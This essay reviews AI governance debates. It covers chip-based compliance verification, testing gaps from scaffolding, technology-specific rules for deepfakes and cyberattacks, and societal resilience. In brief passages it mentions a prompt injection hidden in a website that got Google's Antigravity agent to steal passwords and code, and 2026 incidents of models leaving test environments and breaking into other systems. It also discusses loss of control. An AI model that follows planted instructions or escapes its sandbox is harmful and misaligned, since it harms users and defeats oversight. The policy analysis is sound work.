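Two rival states might agree to limit how they train AI models, but each would suspect the other of cheating, and neither would want foreign inspectors to study its best models. Some researchers hope the chips used for training could provide evidence of compliance instead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe an AI chip with an added processor that could prove certain facts about what the chip has done and what it will do later. A government could then show that a data centre had stayed within an agreed limit, ideally without revealing the model.

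The complete system is still a proposal, though some of its parts exist. Reuel and colleagues point to Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with a protected area designed to keep data confidential and verify the software it runs. But independent experts had done little to test its security, and they had found many weaknesses in similar areas on ordinary processors. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs would probably not be secure enough for rival states to rely on. Those states would need joint oversight of factories, a register of chips and a design they both trusted. As one of several checks, inspectors might examine one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The states would also have to keep track of the powerful chips already in use that lack the extra processor.

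Aarne and Petrie believe governments could expand a basic version fairly quickly if they wanted one. Reuel and colleagues call such uses of hardware "largely unproven" and warn that a government could misuse the same mechanisms to spy on legitimate chip users. Research on hardware-based verification deserves funding, but a treaty could not yet depend on it.

### Accountability, and who does the grading

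Critics worry that technical measures can become a substitute for accountability. A schoolgirl who finds a fake nude of herself online gains little from a watermark that proves it is fake. She wants the picture removed and someone held responsible. The watermark may even leave her worse off if it lets a company claim to have done its part.

Reuel and colleagues largely accept this point. They reject "techno-solutionism", meaning reliance on technical fixes alone for social problems that often involve values, and note that such fixes can escape democratic oversight. Even if a test can estimate how much a model helps an attacker, people must still decide how much help is acceptable. But they reply that good tools can also make people easier to hold to account. If a watermark shows which model made a picture, investigators know which company to approach. Whether the girl benefits then depends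 on a law that obliges the company to act, so the objection applies more to technical measures without rules than to technical measures in general.

A related complaint is that developers choose their own safeguards and judge the results themselves. At least 12 companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the plans differ in which risks they cover and how they define danger. Many give little attention to sexual deepfakes. The plans typically don't set a numerical limit on risk, although the aviation and nuclear industries do. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow their plans, and there is no established way to check, before a model is released, the developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in regulation,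 including the lack of legal powers to gain access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

Some of the missing tools would make it harder for companies to cheat on independent tests. A company could, for example, show an auditor one version of a model and sell another. Reuel and colleagues describe a possible defence in which the auditor would test the model inside a secure group of computers, which would issue a certificate for that exact version. Customers could later check that each answer came from the certified version. But the method needs a lot of extra computing power, and companies may update their models more often than auditors can test them.

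This reply is only partly convincing for now. The AI Office can already demand access to a model, and Illinois will soon require audits, so in some places the law does more than the committee's complaint suggests. But auditors without good tests of their own will tend to use the developer's, and will then miss whatever the developer missed.

### Thin evidence that safeguards work

Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from tests, and much of it from the companies that built the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how well risk management works in the real world. Few companies report incidents systematically, and they vary widely in what they reveal about their safeguards. Models also change so quickly that a careful study may describe a system nobody uses any more. Some popular measures may therefore do almost nothing, and a law requiring them would impose costs for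 little benefit.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

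That argument supports using imperfect safeguards but gives little reason to trust them. It favours measures that are easy to reverse or that produce evidence as they operate. Incident reporting, for example, would show which safeguards failed and how often. Reuel and colleagues found that public databases of AI incidents relied on news stories, which seldom identify the model or safeguards involved. The reports that developers must now send to regulators could fill that gap if they include these details.

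### Gains made outside the model

The last objection is more technical and challenges the whole practice of testing a model before release. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people can greatly increase what an AI system can do without changing the underlying model. They distinguish three main ways of doing this.

*Inference gains* come from using more computing power when a model answers a question, so it can reason for longer or make several attempts. One such technique let a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba match some larger reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

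*Systems gains* come from tools and scaffolding. Scaffolding is software around a model that divides up a task, passes results from one step to the next or coordinates several copies of the model. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools for reading and debugging code, became the first AI agent of its kind to find a software flaw unknown to the program's makers. In 2025 a group backed by the Chinese state built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool to carry out cyberattacks.

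*Asset gains* come from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret data on software flaws. Developers find it very hard to estimate how much these assets help, although they can work with national security authorities to include some of them in tests.

Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills in March and correctly finds them modest. In September somebody publishes a better scaffold, and the same model can now break into systems it couldn't before. The March result is then out of date. Scaffolds are also much cheaper to develop than models, and once people know how to build one, the method spreads freely. Improvements made without retraining also weaken legal thresholds based on training computation. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computing power to produce its answers, which such thresholds do not count.

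One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that most of the striking examples, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, which makes the model the best place to intervene. But they argue that cheaper ways to improve a model's abilities let more people obtain dangerous capabilities, even if the most powerful systems still depend on the best models.

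They want to adapt model testing and add other controls. Developers could test what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the limit of its abilities. They could test again whenever a better scaffold appears. A company that turns somebody else's model into a much more capable hacking or coding agent could share the duty to test it. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, might watch for suspicious surges in use, although this raises serious privacy problems and an attacker's use may not stand out.

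Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a large developer would benefit if some of its duties passed to the companies that build on its models. But the paper's examples are persuasive, and the authors want developers to keep their duties. The AI Act already covers part of the problem. Providers must assess systemic risk until they retire a model, so the AI Office could require new tests after release. The people who build the scaffolds will be harder to deal with, because there are a great many of them, most do nothing dangerous, and no regulator yet has a good way to find the few whose systems need testing.

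## The case for separate rules for each risk

Regulators can use better tests to measure how well a model hacks or fakes photographs, but the law must still specify what the developer has to do about it. For the most capable models, the AI Act relies mainly on a single duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Supporters of separate rules consider that duty too vague because the harms have little in common. For example, a filter that blocks fake nudes does not help keep an AI agent inside its test environment.

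### Why one duty suits unlike harms badly

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace the problem to regulators' experience, which for years was mostly with systems built for one task, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or screening tenants. These systems raise similar worries about fairness and unexplained decisions, so one set of duties fits them fairly well. A general-purpose model can do those tasks too, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce software. These uses raise other worries, such as unsuitable content, invented facts and insecure code.

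A rule that covers all these uses has to leave out the details that make each one dangerous. That leaves properties of the model itself, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but often a poor guide to harm. Wang and colleagues call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They add that the harms belong to different branches of law, each with its own experts. For example, specialists in biological weapons expect to act before anyone gets hurt, while copyright lawyers work with tests that courts have refined over decades.

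This argument supports separate rules, but they need not be rules about AI. A legislature can make it a crime to share a fake nude, whether it was made with an AI model or by cutting and pasting photographs. Such a rule is *technology-neutral* because it governs what people do and the consequences. The legislature can instead require every image generator to have a filter that blocks nudes of real people. This is a *technology-specific* rule, which prescribes how a technology must work. Wang and colleagues prefer neutral rules and treat specific ones as a last resort.

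### An older debate about naming the technology

Lawyers were debating this choice long before chatbots existed. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, pointed out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or the latest device. Existing rules usually cover new tools without trouble. In *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), she cites a Massachusetts court that accepted a name typed at the end of an email as a signature because earlier courts had done the same for telegrams.

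Sometimes, though, the old rules do fail. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses describes four kinds of legal problem that follow a new technology:

- society may want to ban, restrict or encourage something that used to be impossible;
- lawyers may not know how an existing rule applies;
- an existing rule may cover too much or too little;
- the reason for an existing rule may have disappeared.

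In vitro fertilisation raised several of these problems at once. Lawyers did not know whether an embryo in a laboratory was a person, property or something else, and in most places stealing one carried no criminal penalty. A law against sharing intimate photographs would have a similar gap if it covered only real ones.

Many legislators hope to avoid such problems by using neutral wording from the start. Bennett Moses thinks such wording can treat existing technologies fairly but cannot guarantee good results with future ones. She would rely more on courts, agencies and law reform bodies to keep the law up to date. Greenberg is more critical. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* uses four decades of copyright law to argue that neutral drafting often defeats its own purpose.

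The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, an American surveillance law from 1986, offers some support to both sides. *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) argues that forty years of technological change have exposed gaps in the law and that it now needs technology-neutral rules. But parts of it went out of date even though its drafters had meant it to accommodate new technology, as Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) points out.

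Another weakness of specific rules is that companies can design around them. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which targets one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law restricts.

### When a technology-specific rule is justified

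Wang and colleagues would accept a technology-specific rule if it meets three conditions:

- *No practical alternative.* A neutral rule demonstrably cannot deal with the risk.
- *Serious harm from the technology.* The harm is significant, plausible and supported by evidence, and it results from the technology or the way people have configured it.
- *Worth the cost.* The rule does more good than harm.

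Sexual deepfakes come closest to meeting all three. Euronews (2026) reports that women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims, and cites research linking threats to publish sexual images with suicide attempts and self-harm. AI is responsible for much of the scale, because making a convincing fake used to take time and skill. It is harder to show that neutral law is inadequate, because many countries already have criminal penalties, civil claims or takedown duties. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists four European and British regulators that had opened investigations into AI-made sexual images before the EU's new ban. Wang and colleagues reply that people can make such images instantly, cheaply and in large numbers, which makes them harder to find and remove.

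How much a rule restricts legitimate use depends on the product. A nudification app has almost no legitimate use, so society loses very little by banning it. A compulsory filter on a general image generator will also block innocent pictures, and Wang and colleagues concede that users have found ways around existing filters. The app ban is therefore easy to justify, while a filter requirement is justified only if the filters are good enough.

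The evidence of harm from AI-run cyberattacks is fairly strong, because a state-backed Chinese group has already built attacks around Anthropic's coding tool. AI reduces the skill and labour that an attack requires, though cyberattacks predate it. Technology-neutral law already forbids breaking into computers but fails to reach gangs abroad. The main obstacle to a separate rule is that stopping models from finding software flaws would also hinder defenders. A narrower rule might be justified, such as a duty to check the identity of customers who want a model's full hacking abilities.

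A neutral rule that punishes harm afterwards is little use against loss of control if the harm is irreversible. The inadequacy of a neutral rule is therefore the strongest part of the case for separate rules on loss of control, though it is the hardest part to establish for sexual deepfakes. Wang and colleagues compare loss of control to nuclear safety, where the law controls materials and facilities in advance. The harm from loss of control also comes from the technology by definition.

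Wang and colleagues observe that catastrophes of this kind have little or no historical record, which makes it nearly impossible to give them a precise probability. They treat that as a reason to act early, but it also makes it harder to meet their own requirement that the harm be "plausible and evidence-based". The incidents of 2026 prove that models can leave a test environment and break into other companies' systems, but not that a model could cause a catastrophe. This evidence is enough to justify a cheap rule, such as strict isolation while a developer tests a model's hacking skills. The case for a much more expensive rule has to rely on the possible size of the harm rather than on its historical record.

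### The misuse chain

A rule can address a harm without acting on the AI model. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes intentional misuse as a chain in which someone obtains the capabilities they need, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. A rule can apply at any of these stages. With fake nudes, for instance, a developer can remove sexual images from the training data, a platform can find and delete the fakes, and prosecutors can charge the person who made them.

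Anderljung and Hazell generally expect later measures to be more precise, because by then people know more about what has happened. A developer who sees a question about ways to hack a network cannot easily tell whether an intruder or the network's own security engineer is asking. A court that sees the break-in can. Restrictions on capabilities therefore tend to hinder more legitimate users, a problem the authors call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They suggest estimating it by multiplying two ratios:

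value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it destroys benefit, leaving aside what it costs to run.

Suppose an image service receives a million requests, and 1,000 of them are attempts to make a fake nude. Suppose also that one fake nude does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary pictures do good. The value ratio is then about 1. If a filter blocks 90% of the attempts and 1% of the innocent requests, the targetedness ratio is 90, and the product of the two ratios is about 90. The filter is well worth having, even though it blocks about 10,000 innocent requests to stop 900 fakes.

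A filter for questions about hacking might block intruders and defenders at the same rate. Its targetedness ratio would be 1, so it would do more good than harm only if the intruders' total damage exceeded the defenders' total benefit. Some real tools have been only a little better. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a ratio of about 3.

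Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restricting capabilities makes sense when later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted method exists. Some early measures, such as watermarks or records that let investigators trace an output to its maker, barely affect legitimate users. However, the numbers in the formula are often guesses, and the method does not cover loss of control, because they define misuse as intentional and leave out accidents.

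Wang and colleagues use a similar idea, the *risk chain*, to look for obstacles outside AI. Someone who gets a plan for a biological weapon from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory. A rule for the companies that supply these things may therefore do more to prevent an attack than a rule for the chatbot. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), an updated version of the earlier paper, gives the screening of orders for synthetic DNA as an example. Perhaps the best argument for separate rules is that each harm has its own weak points, many of which a general duty on AI developers would not cover.

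### A general law that names particular risks

Lawmakers can also combine the two approaches, as the EU has done by setting a general duty in the AI Act and giving the details in a code of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two tracks in the code. The first is a minimum of four risks that companies must consider, and the second is an open search for dangers that nobody thought to list. The code also directs companies to test models with the tools and scaffolding the models might have in use. Such details would quickly become outdated, and a code is easier to revise than a statute.

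The ban on nudification apps targets a specific harm with a flexible standard. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if users can predictably produce such images without significant technical modification and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The law does not prescribe a particular filter, so companies can adopt better ones as they appear, but it is uncertain what counts as adequate. Regulators and courts have had no time to settle that question, because the ban only became applicable on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

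Critics think the AI Act still puts some risks in the wrong category. Ntow (2025), a master's student at the London School of Economics, objects in the essay *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* that the Act treats deepfakes as a limited risk and mostly requires disclosure. Fraudsters in Hong Kong used a deepfake of company executives to steal $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Ntow wants deepfakes for fraud, impersonation or mass misinformation to count as high-risk, which would bring compulsory controls and audits. The Rathenau Instituut's *Tackling deepfakes in European policy*, a study for the European Parliament, had listed a high-risk classification among its options when the Act was still a proposal.

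The new ban addresses this criticism for sexual images but not for fraud. But a higher risk ranking would probably achieve less than Ntow hopes, because scammers will not carry out risk assessments. Companies that sell voice-cloning software might, but only once the postponed high-risk rules apply. The Rathenau Instituut also warns against relying only on AI rules, because 3D animation can produce similar fakes and much of the harm depends on how platforms and broadcasters spread them.

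Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use or output, and it lists attacks such as tampering with training data and feeding a model deceptive inputs. Gardhouse and colleagues find this list "not well-suited to AI agents", because an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent. In one case, attackers hid instructions in a website that got Google's Antigravity agent to steal a user's passwords and code.

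Article 15's opening sentence seems broad enough to cover that hijacking, since the list only gives examples. It fits much less well when a criminal runs his own agent, because he is not interfering with somebody else's system. The code's rules on cyber offence come closer to that case, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that its safeguards will work well there. Filters and refusals are better at stopping a single harmful request than a long plan.

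### Ageing, gaps, patchworks and headlines

The trouble with Article 15 supports a familiar objection, that specific rules go out of date. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an American law article, argues that people forecast technology too badly to write laws for particular threats, and concludes that "however fast technology may move, the law must not chase it". But some specific rules last longer than others. A ban on making sexual images of people without their consent will still make sense when companies have replaced today's image generators, whereas a list of known attacks may not. Wang and colleagues want lawmakers to build in regular reviews from the start, which would help if someone carries them out.

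Separate rules also leave gaps. The nudification ban doesn't cover a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to ask a pensioner for money, and no specific rule covers a harm that nobody has foreseen. These gaps are a decisive objection to replacing general law with specific rules, but a much weaker one to adding specific rules to a general law, because the general duty still applies to harms the specific rules don't cover.

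Separate rules can also become a patchwork. *Law Proofing the Future* reports that hundreds of technology-specific laws are proposed each year at the US federal level alone. A company with one model might have to follow several definitions of the same thing, which is hardest on small firms. Ntow thinks victims suffer too, because media, cybersecurity and financial regulators work separately and offenders exploit the gaps. Some of the patchwork is unavoidable, since a banking regulator knows more about fraud than an AI regulator does. Shared definitions would reduce the burden without putting every harm under one rule.

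The hardest objection to answer is that specific rules respond to headlines rather than the size of the harm. The EU agreed its ban after an outcry over fake nudes from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. National governments and the European Parliament added it the following spring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The same deal delayed the high-risk rules, which protect people against less visible harms, such as unfair CV-sorting software.

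The harm in the headlines was real and serious in this case. The Rathenau Instituut had suggested banning some uses of deepfakes, including sexual ones, before the AI Act became law, so the scandal increased political support for an existing idea. Making rules in response to scandals would work less well for loss of control, because the event that prompted a rule might be the one the rule was meant to prevent.

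## The case for strengthening society's defences

A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA makes a biological attack harder, even if a chatbot explains every step to the attacker. Some researchers think governments should put much more effort into defences like this, which protect society without changing the AI model. Most want such defences in addition to laws on developers. A few also hope that good defences will make the harshest restrictions on AI unnecessary.

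*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the idea. It defines *adaptation* as reducing the harm society can expect from AI without changing what AI can do or who can use it. The paper compares this with climate policy, where cutting emissions deals with the cause and adaptation deals with the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving helped, but so did changes to the car itself, such as seat belts and crumple zones. The example is therefore better evidence for combining adaptation with changes to the technology than for relying on adaptation alone.

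### From a model to its effects

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain of five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is a criminal who wants secrets from an arms manufacturer. A developer builds a model that writes well (development) and makes it available (diffusion). The criminal has it write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to trick a particular person (use). An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into the company's files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon (impact).

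Measures that act on development or diffusion change what AI can do or who can have it, so the authors call them *capability-modifying*. The developer can train its model to refuse such requests, for instance, or cut off customers who abuse it. Adaptation acts on the rest of the chain, in three ways:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use less likely. The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
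- *Defence* accepts that the emails will arrive and tries to stop them from working. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot them, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- *Remedy* limits the damage after the break-in. The manufacturer can keep some false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen files.

This resembles the misuse chain of Anderljung and Hazell (Anderljung worked on both papers), but it also covers accidents. Criminal penalties count as avoidance, even though courts impose them after the harm, because they mainly deter future offenders.

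### Three worked examples

Bernardi and colleagues apply the scheme to three threats. They offer these examples to help readers think of options, and make no claim about how likely the threats are or how well the measures would work.

| | Election manipulation | Cyberterrorism | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone makes fake political media | Terrorists use AI to attack critical infrastructure | Institutions let AI make more and more decisions |
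| Initial harm | Voters believe false things about the election | Power or other vital services fail | AI makes high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight |
| Impact | The result no longer reflects what voters want | Deaths, economic damage, threats to national security | Harmful decisions, and at worst society loses control for good |
| Avoid | Criminalise interference; make social media users prove they are human | Agree on prosecution across borders; detect intruders early | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions |
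| Defend | Public awareness campaigns, provenance metadata, detection tools | Use AI to find and fix flaws; share information on attacks | Require human approval; audit decisions; protect whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Investigate openly; in extreme cases rerun the vote | Compensation, backup systems, rapid repair plans | Remove harmful AI decision-makers; share incident reports |

Some of the election measures could work against each other. If a campaign persuades people that nobody can tell fakes from real recordings, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, which researchers call the *liar's dividend*. Provenance metadata partly avoids that problem because it can help confirm that a recording is real. Rerunning the vote is the most drastic remedy. Germany and Malawi have rerun elections, but the paper advises caution.

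The cyberterrorism measures are the most convincing of the three sets. Terrorist groups may fear retaliation less than states do, which would make deterrence weaker and defence and remedy more important. Many of the remedies also work without anyone having to predict the cause of the damage. A hospital's backup generator supplies power whether a cyberattack or a storm caused the outage.

The paper treats loss of control as a gradual process rather than an escape from a test environment. AI systems might come to replace company directors, policymakers and military commanders because they seem to do the job better. As their work became harder for people to check, institutions would also turn to AI auditors. In this scenario, nobody intends harm. The paper suggests keeping AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. It also lists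 research to make AI systems act as people wish, which doesn't fit neatly with the other measures because it changes the AI rather than the society around it.

### Why adaptation is a complement

The main reason to add adaptation is that AI capabilities spread. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A law covering every model above that level would have applied to almost nobody in 2020, but it would have reached more and smaller developers each year, and might eventually have reached private individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think enforcing such a law would be impractical and undesirable.

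A rule can cover only the strongest models of the day, which some consider more workable. But people the rule does not cover can then get access to last year's strongest abilities. *Small models, big threats* (2026) recommends media literacy training and better incident reporting for the same reason, to protect against models that need little computing power.

Safeguards on AI models also fail, and some developers leave them out to preserve quality. Strengthening society's defences still helps in both cases. It may also let society tolerate more open release of models, since the usual way to prevent harm from freely downloadable models is to restrict their release.

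Restrictions are still useful because they give society time to build defences. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model while others prepare. They also want defenders to use the strongest models to find and fix software flaws before weaker, widely available models can exploit them.

Preparing is a continuous job, which they describe as a cycle:

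1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Look for possible responses and evaluate them.
3. Put the chosen responses in place, measure how well they work and start again.

Here, *resilience* means society's capacity to keep this cycle going. People can act early if they see a risk coming. For example, two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws was widespread. Sometimes the right response must first be invented, as airbags were. Even a well-understood response may take a long time to arrive. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking, and AI is changing much faster.

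The cycle also depends on AI law. To assess a risk, people outside AI companies need to know what new models can do, how customers use them and what has gone wrong. Developers hold much of that information, so California's incident reports and the EU's compulsory evaluations could help a hospital or a bank prepare, provided regulators share what they learn.

### The dispute over "normal" technology

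In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) called resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI. The article announced a new research organisation, STABL. Its founders expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast that transformation happens.

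Kapoor and colleagues criticise two other camps. One assumes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. It includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. The other understands the obstacles well but wants to keep existing institutions as they are, whereas Kapoor and colleagues would reform them. For example, if AI discovers drugs faster than clinical trials can test them, they would look for ways to make safe testing faster. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but do not think it should be the main defence.

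Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* makes a similar complaint about neglect, and spending figures give it some support. Bengio and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The big exception is the OpenAI Foundation, which has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, though it is unclear how much will go to resilience.

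Kapoor and Narayanan's view goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI with electricity and the internet. The journalist Derek Thompson admires that essay and thinks it fits the economic evidence so far. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks what happens if it is wrong. AI that builds better AI could rapidly develop abilities that strain the economy, the law and government. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses." He also points to dangerous abilities that surprise even a model's developers. He concludes that AI is not normal, and his essay implies support for "extraordinary regulations" that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

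Kapoor and Narayanan replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a government intervention is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They do not rule such measures out, but they want a stronger justification for each.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly argue that restricting AI would take great effort and have little lasting effect. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It works to some degree because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such bottleneck for AI, and think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to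 restrict open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) and even paid access to capable ones. It would then face the same problem with the next technology. If restrictions can delay the spread of these abilities by only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to use that time to prepare.

They also draw on the history of computer security. The internet allowed worms to spread by themselves and teenagers to knock large shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and testing software automatically, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone could download them, but they mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better. The US government did try to restrict encryption in the 1990s, and opened a criminal investigation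 of a programmer who had released encryption software. It later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

This argument is persuasive for software but less so for biology. A company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but vaccinating a population takes months at best. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online critique of the 2025 essay, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments can monitor the materials and equipment a biological attacker would need without controlling AI.

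Their objection to restricting people who are not responsible is also unconvincing when no outsider misuses the model. If a company's own AI agent breaks into someone else's computers, the company is the obvious party to restrict.

### Little evidence, and few ways to measure

Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence that resilience measures work against AI risks. Many are at an early stage or have not been evaluated systematically. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that preparation reduces damage and speeds up recovery, but the review's examples for AI come from events that did not involve AI. Preparing one sector may achieve little if another fails. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

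People do not agree on what they want to measure. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that more than 50 experts gave their views but could not entirely agree on a definition of resilience. A backup team takes it to mean restoring what an AI agent has deleted, while a governance team takes it to mean having proof to show a regulator.

Work on measuring society's defences is at an early stage, as three attempts show. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating a country on its vulnerability, its capacity to cope with a shock and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. For cyber risks, the indicators might include reliance on digital services, the number of security professionals and the supply of future ones. A trial on Australia found possible gaps in areas such as medical stockpiles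 and the cybersecurity workforce. But the researchers could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no agreed benchmark and no scores for other countries.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on 16 indicators of what a company that sells AI agents does for society's resilience. They found good coverage of areas where resilience suits Microsoft's product strategy, such as security products and controls on an agent's identity. Evidence was weaker on emergency shutdown duties, compensation for people an agent harms and public disclosure of incidents. The study covers one company and only what it publishes, so Microsoft may do more or less than its documents show. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from commercial incentives, and it suggests that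 a law would add most in the weaker areas.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that predicting the most likely crisis is a poor way for governments to prepare. Influenza topped Britain's list of risks for years, but the plans did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19 that people spread without symptoms. So the researchers collected a wide range of AI crisis scenarios from published sources and asked which government capabilities each would require. They found that existing institutions could partly handle the cyber and biological crises but were much less prepared for loss of control. This result is tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice.

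### Slow defenders

Critics doubt that institutions can adapt as fast as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this, since a criminal doesn't have to retrain a workforce or get a budget approved to use a new model. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, explain that many organisations will be slow because they are "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and employ few security staff. A British government survey found that only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Such weak security was a tolerable risk while skilled attackers were too few to target most firms. AI makes each extra attack much cheaper, but Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to invest only after they have suffered serious damage.

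Supporters of resilience can reply that the best defences do not depend on every small firm acting. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, millions of users get the repair. Governments can also pay to defend schools, hospitals and power grids, as Kapoor and Narayanan propose. These measures would help a great deal with common software, but less with the old custom-built systems that many organisations run.

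Meanwhile, AI adoption is giving society more to defend. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can make it safe. They recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. Protection is cheapest to build in now, before operators depend on systems that are expensive to change.

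### Who pays

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies. Critics object that the burden then falls on others. Banks have to hire staff to call customers back, hospitals have to buy backup systems, and pensioners have to learn to distrust a grandchild's voice. Simons and colleagues note the objection that talk of resilience treats harmful technology as inevitable and leaves everyone affected to adjust. Developers bear only part of the cost of the risks they create, according to Bengio and colleagues, which also gives them little reason to invest in other people's defences.

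Adaptation does not settle who pays for it. A legislature can make AI companies liable for damage, require insurance or charge them for a compensation fund. Bernardi and colleagues want penalties for harmful uses and include compensation among their remedies, though money cannot make up for every harm. But these measures impose new legal duties, so resilience is a cheap alternative to regulation only if victims and taxpayers pay for it.

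### What would it mean to adapt to loss of control?

Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control to their framework but left it out because existing definitions were not developed enough to measure a society against. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, describes the broader difficulty of preparing for incidents nobody has seen.

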